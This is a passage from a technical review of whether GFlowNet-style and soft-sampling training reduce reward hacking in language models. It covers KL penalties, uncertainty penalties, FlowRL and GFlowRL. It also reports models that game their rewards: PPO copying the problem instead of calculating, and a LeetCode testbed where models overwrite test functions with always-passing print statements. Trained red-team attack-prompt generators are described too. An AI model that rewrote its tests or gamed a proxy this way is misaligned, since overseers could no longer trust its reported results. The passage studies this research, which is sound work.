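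For a sampler that follows the reward alone, p(y) = R(y)/Z, the theorem's training reward is log R and the condition becomes Σ R(y)/R̃(y) ≤ 1, so again every answer's true reward must be higher than its proxy reward.

The KL penalty gives a more useful result. Repeating the proof with the penalty in place of the entropy bonus changes the condition to

Σ base(y) · exp( β · (r(y) − r̃(y)) ) ≤ 1

Now an overrated answer counts only in proportion to how often the base model writes it. In the programming example, if genuine solutions are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the sum is 1.01 at β = 5, so the hack falls just outside the set. With the allowance needed to include the hack, the sampler's guaranteed average true reward is 0.13 at β = 5, 0.33 at β = 10, 0.13 at β = 20 and 0.01 at β = 50. The actual averages are much higher (0.47, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.40), but they also rise and then fall.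 A large error on a rare output does little damage at a small β, but at a large β the guarantee is close to zero. The variety of the answers adds nothing to this protection.

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments with simulated robots show that learning varied behaviour can help when the environment changes but the goal stays the same. In one task, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, some of which still worked. In a peg-insertion task, both policies coped with small shifts of the target, only the maximum-entropy policy coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and both failed at larger ones. The paper also tested a changed reward on four control tasks, but it used the worst reward in the set covered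 by its theorem, which is the training reward plus a bonus for unlikely actions. The maximum-entropy method already trains on that bonus, so the result confirms the theorem but doesn't test an exploit.

### Variety is not doubt about the reward

Suppose a reward model gives four answers the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 on each of two prompts. One prompt resembles thousands of examples from its training, and the other is unlike anything it has seen. A sampler that picks answers in proportion to reward alone will choose the top-scoring answer 40% of the time on both prompts, regardless of how likely the score of 4 is to be right.

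A developer who does doubt the score can put the doubt into the reward. Say there is an even chance that D is worth 4 or 0, so its average value is 2. These are the probabilities of answering D, with weights of exp(βr) and no base model:

| | Scored 4, no doubt | Scored 2, the average of 4 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 64% | 20% |
| β = 3 | 95% | 4.5% |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0% |

Stronger optimization makes D rarer if the reward includes the doubt and more common if it doesn't. In the second case, a soft sampler only limits the damage.

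Eysenbach and Levine also show in their appendix how to protect against a list of possible rewards. They look for a training reward r\* that satisfies the theorem's condition against every reward on the list. This reward must be pessimistic, lying below all the others, and maximum-entropy training on it then has a guarantee that covers the whole list. They tested the method on ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible rewards. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable worst case, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.60 for choosing actions at random and 0.56 for maximizing the lowest of the five rewards for each action. Spreading choices over several actions therefore does help once the training reward accounts for uncertainty about which reward is correct.

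An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proved that a suitable training reward exists for any list. The reward in its proof is the logarithm of the robust policy's probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

### Subtracting the doubt from the score

Language models have far too many possible answers for anyone to list the rewards each might deserve. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate the doubt for each answer and subtract it from the score before Best-of-N makes its choice. The method works as follows:

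1. Take the internal activations that the reward model produces for an answer at one of its layers.
2. Train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce those activations on typical answers, which the language model itself writes to a set of training questions. This takes no human labels.
3. For each new answer, measure the predictor's error. The error is small for answers like those in its training and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones.
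4. Subtract a multiple of the error from the reward model's score, and keep the answer with the highest result.

Researchers have long used such prediction errors in the opposite way, as a curiosity bonus that encourages an agent to explore unfamiliar situations. Whether to reward or penalise these errors depends on whether the output will be checked. An unfamiliar molecule is worth testing in a laboratory because the result will correct the proxy reward. If an unfamiliar answer goes straight to a user, there is no such correction, only the risk that the proxy is wrong.

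Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of questions, using between 1 and 512 drafts per question. The true reward was whether the chosen answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the other two sets were unfamiliar to it. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of drafts, followed by the accuracy at 512:

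| Questions | Reward model alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on all three sets rose and then fell as the number of drafts grew. Subtracting the penalty cut the fall from 7.7 points to 1.5 on GSM8K and from 15.6 to 7.5 on BigBench-Hard, but only from 3.0 to about 2.3 on MATH-500. The paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as improving steadily with more drafts, which doesn't fit the remaining 1.5-point drop. In one example, a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model alone and 996th with the penalty.

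A predictor that imitated random features did much worse than one that imitated the reward model's activations, reaching at most 74.9% at 512 drafts, compared with 81.0% in the same test. A larger predictor that reproduced the activations more accurately also did slightly worse, apparently because it reproduced them well for unfamiliar answers too.

Yu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the base model's. The earlier method stopped accuracy from falling as the number of drafts increased, but struggled to beat ordinary Best-of-N run with its best number of drafts. They say this is because it penalizes every unusual answer equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. The KL penalty does the same, and so does the proportional sampler that shares its optimum. A developer could combine the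 approaches by using the reduced score as r in exp(βr), but Yu and colleagues tested the reduced score only with Best-of-N.

However, unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error. On the two harder sets, ignoring the score and picking the most typical draft gave the best results, but this method can't find a correct answer that looks unusual. The predictor also learns what is typical from the language model's own answers, so it can count the model's frequent mistakes as typical. On the harder programming task from an earlier section, the base model's answers contain a hundred hacks for every solution, so a penalty based on a predictor trained on them could favour the hacks.

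## What did the first GFlowNet language-model experiment show about a flawed reward?

The theorem that Hu and colleagues cited to explain their experiment does not cover answers that the reward overrates, so the experiment has to be assessed without it. They trained one model with a GFlowNet objective and another with PPO to solve arithmetic problems using a calculator. The GFlowNet model solved far more problems, while the PPO model produced high-reward strings that were not valid uses of the calculator. They concluded that GFlowNet fine-tuning is robust to errors in the reward. But in all three examples in their appendix, the PPO model's string has a higher reward than the GFlowNet model's correct solution, so an exact proportional sampler would write the PPO model's string more often. The GFlowNet model also started with 50 worked solutions, and without them it scored below the PPO model.

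### The task and its reward

The problems used only addition and subtraction, such as 9 + 4 − 8. The model was a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-J that had already been trained to follow instructions. It could write only numbers and operators. Whenever it wrote an equals sign, a calculator evaluated the last two terms before the sign and inserted the result. For 9 + 4 − 8, a correct solution is to write "9 + 4 =", get 13, write "13 − 8 =" and get 5. Hu and colleagues limited the calculator to two terms because a model could otherwise "cheat" by entering the whole problem at once.

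The training data consisted of 1,000 problems with answers and another 50 with worked solutions, all using three or four numbers. The tests used new problems with three, four or five numbers.

Nothing in the reward checks the working. Write X for the problem, Z for the model's working and Y for the correct answer. The reward is the probability that the base model gives to all three written one after another:

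log R(Z) = log p(X) + log p(Z | X) + log p(Y | X, Z)

The term log p(X) is the same for any working. The middle term is higher when the working is predictable text. The last term is meant to reward a good calculation, and it is higher when the correct answer is easy to predict from the working. But the last term can never exceed zero, and each extra token of working usually lowers the middle term.

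If the base model would guess the right answer one time in 20 with no calculation, a perfect calculation can add at most log 20, or about 3, to the log reward. If the calculation's extra tokens lower the log reward by more than that, it gets a lower reward than a bare guess.

Hu and colleagues knew that the reward was flawed. The base model sometimes gave incorrect reasoning a very high probability, so they put three problems with handwritten solutions before the text when computing the reward. They say this helped to some extent.

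The table gives the percentage of test problems each method solved, with the calculator available to all of them:

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples in the prompt | 10.2% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Base model, 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
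| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO did better than the base model with no examples in its prompt but worse than the base model with 20. The GFlowNet did much better than every other method, even on problems longer than any it had trained on.

### The copied expression had the higher reward

PPO learned to skip the calculation. Given 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, it wrote the same expression again and never used an equals sign, so the calculator did nothing. Language models tend to give repeated text a high probability, and the reward was a language model's probability. The appendix sets PPO's working beside the GFlowNet's on three problems. The GFlowNet calculated correctly, one step at a time, in all three. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, it added 8 and 7 to get 15, then 2 to get 17, then 7 to get 24. PPO's working had the higher reward each time:

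| Problem | PPO's working | Log reward, PPO | Log reward, GFlowNet | Ratio of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 9 + 8 | 1 − 9 − 8 | −13.17 | −27.75 | 2.1 million |
| 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | −2.39 | −11.72 | 11,000 |
| 7 − 5 + 8 − 0 − 6 | 7 − 5 + | −1.22 | −7.99 | 870 |

(On the slides for their 2024 conference talk, Hu and colleagues print the first problem as 1 − 9 − 8, which makes PPO's string an exact copy. The log rewards are the same in both versions.)

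PPO found high-reward outputs, which Hu and colleagues rightly call overoptimization. But their explanation of the GFlowNet's success, that it matches the whole distribution, doesn't fit these rewards. A sampler that matched this distribution would write the copy of 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 about 11,000 times as often as the GFlowNet's correct solution. The GFlowNet got most four-number problems right, so it was probably far from its target distribution on problems like this one.

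Three pairs of strings aren't enough to estimate how often an exact sampler would hack. Hu and colleagues chose the examples, and the rate depends on the total reward of all correct solutions compared with the total for all spurious strings. Many correct solutions with low rewards could together outweigh one copy. But in the first example that would take two million solutions with the same reward as the GFlowNet's, and a problem with three numbers has only a handful of short correct solutions. Variants of the spurious strings, such as the truncated copy in the third example, also add to the spurious total.

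The size of the ratios is also less certain than their direction. The formula includes the probability of the problem in the reward. A model that can't predict random digits would give five of them a probability of about 1 in 100,000, or a log of −11.5, so the −1.22 in the third example can't include the problem. Leaving it out doesn't affect the ratios, because the problem is the same for both strings. If the figures were averages per token, the totals would be even further apart, since PPO's strings are shorter in every pair.

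Hu and colleagues describe the same weakness when they discuss the GFlowNet's remaining mistakes. On 0 + 5 − 6 − 1 − 6, it calculated correctly as far as −1, subtracted the last 6, and then added the remaining 1 instead of subtracting it, which gave −6 instead of −8. In other cases it left out a number or copied the wrong one. They suggest that the reward model scores solutions with such small errors as highly as correct ones, so the GFlowNet writes them too. They propose using a better, possibly larger, reward model. A proportional sampler would also write copied expressions, which have much higher rewards than the correct solutions in the examples.

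### Fifty worked solutions

If the target favoured copying, something else must have kept the GFlowNet on the correct procedure. The GFlowNet also trained on a store of texts, which Hu and colleagues filled with the worked solutions before training began. PPO has no such store, and they don't mention giving it the worked solutions in any other way.

They also trained the GFlowNet with fewer worked solutions in the store:

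| Problem length | No worked solutions | 10 | 25 | 50 | PPO, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 numbers | 22.6% | 58.6% | 48.8% | 95.2% | 30.6% |
| 4 numbers | 5.8% | 52.3% | 56.8% | 75.4% | 13.7% |
| 5 numbers | 3.4% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 5.6% |

Without worked solutions, the GFlowNet scored lower than PPO at every length. On problems with four or five numbers, it did no better than the base model without examples. The table has no error margins for the smaller stores of solutions, and the drop from 58.6% to 48.8% between 10 and 25 solutions suggests that results vary considerably between runs. The gap between 22.6% and 95.2% is much too large to be explained by this variation.

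Hu and colleagues suspect that without good examples the model rarely finds a correct solution and so has nothing to learn from. The slides also list exploration as a remaining challenge. They include no samples from the GFlowNet that started with an empty store, so it is unclear whether that model copied expressions as PPO did or failed in some other way.

Starting examples mattered much less on another task in the paper, where the model classified sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective. The examples for that task were explanations the base model had written, and removing them lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points, compared with 37 to 73 points when the worked solutions were removed in the arithmetic experiment.

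The worked solutions explain only part of the GFlowNet's result. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model directly on them, reached 19.6% on problems with four numbers, compared with 75.4% for the GFlowNet. So the GFlowNet gained a great deal from the reward and the 1,000 problems that had only answers. This is good evidence that GFlowNet fine-tuning can turn a few demonstrations into a skill that carries over to longer problems, but that is a different claim from saying it is robust to a wrong reward.

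Starting PPO from the supervised model, which had already learned to use the calculator, would have helped to separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model. If PPO had gone back to copying while the GFlowNet kept calculating, the training method would have mattered. Even then, the log rewards suggest that the GFlowNet kept calculating because it had not learned its target well. In the film-review task, the store ranked texts by reward and dropped the lowest ones. If it worked the same way here, a copied expression would have displaced worked solutions as soon as the model wrote one. The more often the GFlowNet came across copies, the more its training would have pushed it towards them.

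### Temperatures and the KL penalty

The experiment also differs from a plain comparison between a maximizer and a sampler that follows the reward, because Hu and colleagues trained the GFlowNet with a reward temperature T, which changes the target from R to R^(1/T). They lowered T from 1.1 to 0.5 over the first 150 of 1,000 training steps, so the target was the square of the reward for the rest of training. If the log rewards in the table are the values before the temperature is applied, squaring raises the ratio for 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 from 11,000 to about 127 million. The GFlowNet's final target therefore favoured copying more than a target proportional to reward would have.

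The PPO run did not purely maximize reward either, because it had a KL penalty. The penalty's weight started at 0.2, and the training program adjusted it during the run. A fixed weight of 0.2 corresponds to β = 5. If PPO's reward was log R, which the paper does not specify, its optimum at that weight would be proportional to the base model's probability of the working times R⁵. This would be a sharper target than the GFlowNet's R², adding to the runs' differences in algorithm and training examples.

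At test time, the GFlowNet generated its answers at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most likely token at each step. If a model gives the right token a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%, sampling at 0.1 picks the right one 98% of the time. Hu and colleagues then combined the results of several samples, 10 for the GFlowNet. The accuracy figures therefore measure the model's most likely behaviour. A sampler that copied the expression 30% of the time at its normal temperature could still score close to 100%. As in the programming example, a proportional sampler may hack in a small share of its outputs, and those hacks would have little effect on these accuracy figures.

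### The same objective on a task with known answers

Hu and colleagues used subtrajectory balance, a variant of trajectory balance that compares every pair of points within a text. A later conference paper, *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (Wang, Lu and Wang, 2026), tested whether this objective produces the intended distribution. The researchers applied it to a language model with one billion parameters, which had to write arithmetic expressions equal to 24. They could list every correct expression and compare the trained model's distribution with the intended one. Because a program can check these expressions exactly, the test doesn't show how the method handles a flawed reward.

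Training with subtrajectory balance and a store of high-reward outputs like the one in the 2023 paper gave correct expressions only 22.9% of the time. When the researchers filled the store with samples from the full list of correct expressions, accuracy fell to 0.6%. They traced the failure to the probability of ending the text. The objective sets many overlapping conditions on that probability, and the model can reduce its loss by shifting it everywhere instead of learning which tokens to write. They call this termination drift. In the first of these runs, the log probability of stopping where the text stopped was about −80. The drift persisted in larger models on a molecule-design task, where 31% of the outputs were valid with 3 billion parameters, 39% with 8 billion and 80% with 32 billion.

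The GFlowNet in the 2023 arithmetic experiment solved most of its problems, so its drift can't have been this severe. But a high score under this objective is not evidence that a model samples in proportion to its reward, and the log rewards suggest that this one did not.

Wang and colleagues also found that the stored examples can matter more than the loss. With the store of high-reward outputs, ordinary trajectory balance was correct 100% of the time but produced only about five different correct expressions. With samples from the full list in the store, it was correct 92% of the time and produced about 5,200. PPO and GRPO, which ran without a store, were correct less than 1% of the time and found one correct expression each.

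Wang and colleagues attribute a similar loss of variety on the molecule task to the difference between maximizing reward and sampling in proportion to it. The reinforcement learning runs on the arithmetic task had no stored examples, and PPO apparently had none in 2023 either, so neither experiment separates the effect of the objective from that of the examples.

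## Have later GFlowNet-style methods been tested for reward hacking?

None of the four studies described here compares how often a GFlowNet-trained model and one trained to maximize reward exploit errors in the reward. Since 2024, researchers have applied GFlowNet-style training to attack prompts, preference data, mathematics and code, on models of up to 235 billion parameters. They measured accuracy and variety, and on mathematics and code they found more of both than with PPO or GRPO. It is doubtful that the largest models sample in proportion to their reward, because their training loss divides by the length of the answer, which moves the target close to that of reward maximization.

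### Attack prompts and a classifier's mistakes

Red-teaming is the search for prompts that make a language model produce harmful text, so that developers can fix the weakness. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained a language model to write such prompts. The reward for a prompt x has two factors:

R(x) = exp( (1/T) · average of log P(toxic) ) · base(x)^(1/S)

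P(toxic) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target model's reply is toxic, and the average is over several replies. The second factor is the prompt's probability under a reference language model. T and S are temperatures, and a smaller T makes the toxicity factor more sharply peaked.

The reward includes the second factor because simple filters catch unnatural prompts and because the classifier makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues expect that with a much smaller T the model would probably write prompts from "potentially spurious modes of the toxicity classifier", meaning texts that score highly by mistake and have very low probability under the reference model. With a very small S, it would write natural prompts that aren't toxic. So they expect a GFlowNet to hack its reward once the proxy gets enough weight, and they rely on the reference model to prevent this, which is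 consistent with the calculations in earlier sections.

The balance between toxicity and fluency in the reward is hard to set. In one example, three grammatical prompts have nearly equal toxicity scores (logarithms of −0.06, −0.01 and −0.04), but their fluency factors have logarithms of −83, −88 and −26. The third prompt, which is much shorter, therefore gets a reward about e^57 times as large as the first.

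Because training was so sensitive to the peaks in the reward, Lee and colleagues added another stage. They stored the prompts that passed thresholds for both toxicity and fluency, then went back to the model from before this training and trained it to imitate them. The resulting model is closer to a quantilizer than to a model that samples in proportion to R, since a prompt far above the thresholds gets no more weight than one just above them. A prompt that the classifier overrates still counts as much as a genuine attack if it passes both thresholds.

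### Preference data without a reward model

Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024) developed GDPO, a GFlowNet version of DPO, partly because, they argue, DPO overfits its preference data and picks up the labellers' biases. Like DPO, GDPO has no separate reward model. A preferred answer gets a reward based on its probability under the reference model, and a rejected one gets practically none. An extra term helps the model learn where an answer should end.

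The GDPO experiments used models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, trained on dialogue and on summaries. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers, and a separate program measured how much the answers to a prompt differed in meaning. On dialogue, GDPO scored 69.0 for diversity and DPO scored 35.3. GPT-4 preferred GDPO's answer to the reference answer 43.7% of the time, with a standard error of 9 points, and DPO's 51.8% of the time. Sampling from the DPO model at a higher temperature raised its diversity to 50.8 but cut its win rate to 20.6%. On summaries, GDPO did worse than several other methods.

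GPT-4's verdicts could serve as a true reward, because the training signal came from other judges. But Kwon and colleagues compare only the finished models. To detect overfitting, they would have needed to track both the training signal and GPT-4's verdicts during training and check whether they diverged. By GPT-4's verdicts alone, the GFlowNet model was no better than the one they suspected of overfitting.

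### FlowRL and GFlowRL

The largest experiments concern reasoning. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter model on programming, with a reward based on the outcome. Their loss for an answer y with L tokens is

( log Z + (1/L) · log [ p(y) / base(y) ] − β · r̂(y) )²

This is the trajectory balance loss for the tilted distribution, with two changes. The first is the division by L, which was added because log p(y) is a sum over as many as 8,000 tokens and the updates exploded without it. The second is the use of r̂ in place of the reward, where r̂ is the reward minus the average over the group of eight answers to the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. A small network learns to predict log Z from the prompt, and β is 15. Each answer's loss also has an importance weight as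 a correction, because a slightly older version of the model wrote the answer.

In GFlowRL, Liu and colleagues replaced the network for log Z with the average of βr(y) − log[p(y)/base(y)] over the group of answers, using β = 8. They also limited how much a single answer can change the model, allowing larger upward corrections than downward ones. Removing this limit cut accuracy by 3.9 points.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, a Codeforces programming rating for the 7-billion-parameter models, and a diversity score. For the diversity score, Liu and colleagues asked another language model to rate the variety in 16 attempts at the same problem from 1 to 5.

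| Method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | Codeforces | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 22.7% | 887 | – |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 1,314 | 1.21 |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 1,403 | 1.15 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 1,549 | 2.64 |
| FlowRL, noise for log Z | 36.2% | 44.7% | – | – |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 50.4% | 1,646 | 3.93 |

GFlowRL's lead over GRPO was smaller on larger and stronger models. It was 2.5 points on a 30-billion-parameter model that started at 74.5%, and 1.0 point on the 235-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, however, GFlowRL trained for 30 steps and GRPO for 100 because of GPU limits.

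Zhu and colleagues' headline gains of 10.0 points over GRPO and 5.1 over PPO come from the 32-billion-parameter model. On the smaller model, the gains were 3.2 and 3.7 points. When they dropped the importance weights, FlowRL's accuracy on the smaller model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO. This one implementation detail therefore made more difference on that model than the choice between FlowRL and GRPO. The results tables don't include the spread between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller gaps is due to chance.

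The diversity score is also weak evidence of robustness. The judge's instructions cover how many different approaches the attempts take, but not whether those approaches work. A model that failed in many different ways could score highly, and an exploit would count as one more approach.

The accuracy gains are real, since the test problems were new and have known answers. But neither study scored the trained models with a more reliable check than the one used in training, or looked through their outputs for exploits. If a program can pass the tests without solving the problem, a method that finds such programs will gain both training reward and benchmark accuracy. Liu and colleagues also trained a model to write attack prompts, a task with a noisier reward. Its attacks succeeded 82.5% of the time on one benchmark and 79.5% on another, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for the best earlier method.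 FlowRL failed to converge on this task. A language model and a classifier judged whether attacks succeeded, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often those judgments were wrong.

### What dividing by length does to the target

Suppose the loss is zero for every answer, as it would be for a perfectly trained model. With r for the reward, this means

(1/L) · log [ p(y) / base(y) ] = βr(y) − log Z

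Multiplying by L and taking exponentials gives

p(y) = base(y) · exp( L · (βr(y) − log Z) )

If every answer has the same length, exp(−L · log Z) is the same constant for all of them, and it does the job of the partition function. The target is then proportional to

base(y) · exp( Lβ · r(y) )

The training target is therefore a tilted distribution with inverse temperature Lβ, not β. Liu and colleagues derive the same result in an appendix. They call the effect of length division a mild bias that is acceptable for the sake of stable training, and they argue that it is mild by considering answers of different lengths. They don't discuss how large Lβ becomes. With their default β of 8 and answers of 1,000 tokens, Lβ is 8,000, and sampling from the tilted distribution is then practically the same as maximizing reward.

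In the programming example from earlier sections, hacks outnumber genuine solutions above an inverse temperature of about 46. With β = 1, a 100-token program has an inverse temperature of 100, and 99.5% of the target's outputs are hacks. For 1,000-token answers, a developer would need β = 0.01 to lower the inverse temperature to 10, where 2.6% of outputs in the example are hacks. The smallest β in either study was 1.

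A large Lβ does less damage when answers are scored only as right or wrong, because the ratio of hacks to genuine solutions then stays the same at any inverse temperature. A large Lβ is reasonable for mathematics problems with reliable answer checks. It would be dangerous with a learned reward model that gives every answer a slightly different score, because a small error in the top score would decide which answer the model favors.

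Answers of different lengths cause another distortion, because exp(−L · log Z) is no longer a constant. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, half of those times in 1,000 tokens and half in 2,000, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Wrong answers practically vanish from the target, so the two kinds of correct answer must share all the probability. Write u for the factor that multiplies the probability of the shorter ones. The longer ones get u², because their exponent is twice as large, and

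0.05u + 0.05u² = 1

gives u = 4. The shorter solutions end up with 20% of the probability and the longer ones with 80%, although the base model wrote them equally often and both are correct. If the base model solved the problem only 1% of the time, the longer solutions would be about 14 times as common as the shorter ones. Liu and colleagues expect little distortion, because lengths vary only modestly within a group on reasoning benchmarks, but the example needs no more than a factor of two. A padded exploit would gain from the same effect.

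GFlowRL's formulas have an additional problem. As printed, the estimate of log Z does not divide by length, while the loss does. Take answers of equal length again and average the zero-loss condition over the model's own answers. This gives

log Z = (average of βr) − KL(p ‖ base) / L

whereas the estimate gives

log Z = (average of βr) − KL(p ‖ base)

Both can hold only if the KL divergence is zero. The model must then match the reference model, which satisfies the loss only if all answers have the same reward. The proof that GFlowRL's loss leads to the tilted distribution leaves out the division by length, so it doesn't cover this case. If the training code divides by length in both places, the contradiction disappears and the target is the tilted distribution with inverse temperature Lβ.

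### Do the trained models match any target?

FlowRL's target varies because r̂ depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. In a group of eight, a correct answer's r̂ is about 2.6 if it is the only correct one, 1 if four are correct, and about 0.4 if seven are. The same answer to the same prompt can have an exponent of 40 in one training step and 6 in another, before accounting for length.

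The experiment that replaced log Z with noise, mentioned in the first section, makes it hard to believe that FlowRL matches a distribution. The noise did no harm in the 7-billion-parameter model, probably because it was small compared with the reward term. When half of a group's answers are correct, βr̂ is 15 for the correct answers and −15 for the wrong ones, while the noise has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise therefore almost never changes the direction of an update, so training raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, much as GRPO does with its own group-normalised rewards. The loss can't come near zero in this version, because a correct answer would need an average of about two million times the reference model's probability for each token, and no token's probability can exceed 1.

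With 32 billion parameters, using noise instead of the learned log Z lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, so the learned log Z helped somewhat. But the noisy version still beat both PPO and GRPO at both sizes, so FlowRL's lead over GRPO on these benchmarks can't be mainly due to matching a reward distribution. Liu and colleagues report only 25.3% for a version with a constant log Z, hardly better than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, and they don't explain why a constant should do so much worse than noise.

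They also tested the methods on an artificial problem with a known answer, a mixture of three separate clusters of points in 100 dimensions. After 100 training steps, GRPO fitted the target best because the others had made little progress. After 500 steps, roughly the length of a reasoning model's reinforcement learning, GRPO had collapsed onto a single cluster. FlowRL spread its samples almost evenly over the space and missed the clusters, with or without the noise. GFlowRL spread its samples across the clusters better than the others did. This supports the claim that GFlowRL covers several good answers, but the problem was small, had a correct target and involved no language model.

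The effect of β is another hint that trained models don't reach their targets on long answers. If they did, β = 5 and β = 15 should give almost the same results, because both targets contain almost only correct answers. In FlowRL, average accuracy was 31.3% at β = 5, 35.6% at 15 and 35.1% at 30. Perhaps β matters there mostly because it makes the reward larger relative to the errors in log Z. GFlowRL was less sensitive to β, with accuracies between 37.2% and 38.2% for β from 1 to 10 in short runs, and 36.4% at 15.

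As in the 2023 arithmetic experiment, the sampling settings at test time favoured likely outputs and would have hidden rare hacks. Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6. Liu and colleagues list an evaluation temperature of 1, but their settings limit sampling at each step to the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability.

An appendix to the earlier version of *FlowRL*, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), proves that minimizing the divergence from the tilted distribution is the same as maximizing

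E_p[ βr(y) − log Z + log base(y) ] + entropy(p)

They interpret this objective as reward plus a preference for varied answers, but its last two terms add up to −KL(p ‖ base), so apart from a constant it is the regularised maximizer's objective. Under the settings that Liu and colleagues list for GRPO, FlowRL and GFlowRL, the KL coefficient is zero, so the GRPO runs had no such penalty. FlowRL and GFlowRL still have the reference model inside their losses. The comparison with GRPO therefore changes both the target and the algorithm, and even the accuracy gains can't be credited to GFlowNet training alone.

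### A testbed where hacks are visible

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) measures reward hacking on a task built from LeetCode programming problems, in which hacks can be told apart from honest answers. Wu and Tang trained two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, with GRPO. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. In the hacking condition, the model could also overwrite the function that runs the tests, though no prompt told it to. Such overwriting is easy to detect automatically. A control run without write access shows how the same model trains when it can't cheat.

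The models went through three phases. In about the first ten steps, they often tried to rewrite the tests, but most attempts failed because the new tests contained checks that their own programs couldn't pass. For the next fifteen steps or so, they went back to solving problems honestly, with little success on medium and hard ones, so measuring hacking only at step 20 would have missed it. Then they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always pass, and hacking became dominant. The pattern appeared in both models across five random seeds.

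Whether and when the models returned to hacking depended on how often honest solutions earned reward. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while the 3-billion-parameter model, which solved fewer, still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made both models return to hacking earlier.

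They measured the final models' hacking rate on test problems where the models still had write access, and their rate of correct solutions on problems without it. A model therefore can't raise its measured skill by cheating. The FlowRL and GFlowRL studies report only the rate of correct solutions.

Clear labels also let researchers test hack detectors meant for cases where no simple rule exists. Wu and Tang looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences that aren't. In pairs of one hack and one honest answer, the hack scored higher along this direction 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for directions such as formality or wordiness. They then subtracted a penalty based on this score from the reward before GRPO's update. They report that this penalty suppressed hacking more reliably than removing the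 same direction from the activations while the model writes.

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have run a GFlowNet-trained model in such a testbed. No published study appears to give a GFlowNet-style method and a maximizer the same flawed reward, vary the flaw, and count the hacks. Such a study could test a prediction of the theory. In Wu and Tang's task, a successful rewrite and a correct solution both earn 3.5 points, so an exact sampler would keep the untrained model's ratio of hacks to solutions. A few thousand samples from the untrained model would give a rough estimate of that ratio.

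Because of this tie, the task can't show whether a softer target helps. Testing that would require several values of β and a reward that scores the hack slightly above an honest solution, as in the programming example. For a fair comparison, the reward-maximizing method would need a matching KL penalty. For GFlowRL's target at β = 8 and answers of 1,000 tokens, the matching penalty weight is 1/8,000 (0.000125), an eighth of the smallest non-zero weight in the study of judges described earlier. To test sampling at a moderate inverse temperature, a developer would first have to remove the division by length from the loss or divide β by the typical answer length.

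## What happens when other systems soften their selection by reward?

Researchers have varied the strength of selection and checked the results against another reward, both in systems that choose among finished drafts from a language model and in image generators. Softer selection among drafts reduces hacking when the pool is large, but drawing fewer drafts and keeping the best one does about as well. The image results look better for sampling. In one comparison, a sampler and a maximizer reached the same proxy score, but the sampler's images did much better on a reward that neither had optimized.

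### Soft Best-of-N

Soft Best-of-N draws N drafts from the base model, as ordinary Best-of-N does, but then picks one at random, giving draft i the probability

exp(βr_i) / [ exp(βr_1) + … + exp(βr_N) ]

At β = 0 this returns an ordinary sample from the base model, and as β grows it turns into Best-of-N. It needs no training and no value for Z. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, examined how it behaves when the proxy contains errors. They start from a known formula for the probability that the method returns output y:

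p_N(y) = base(y) · exp(βr(y)) · E[ 1 / A ]

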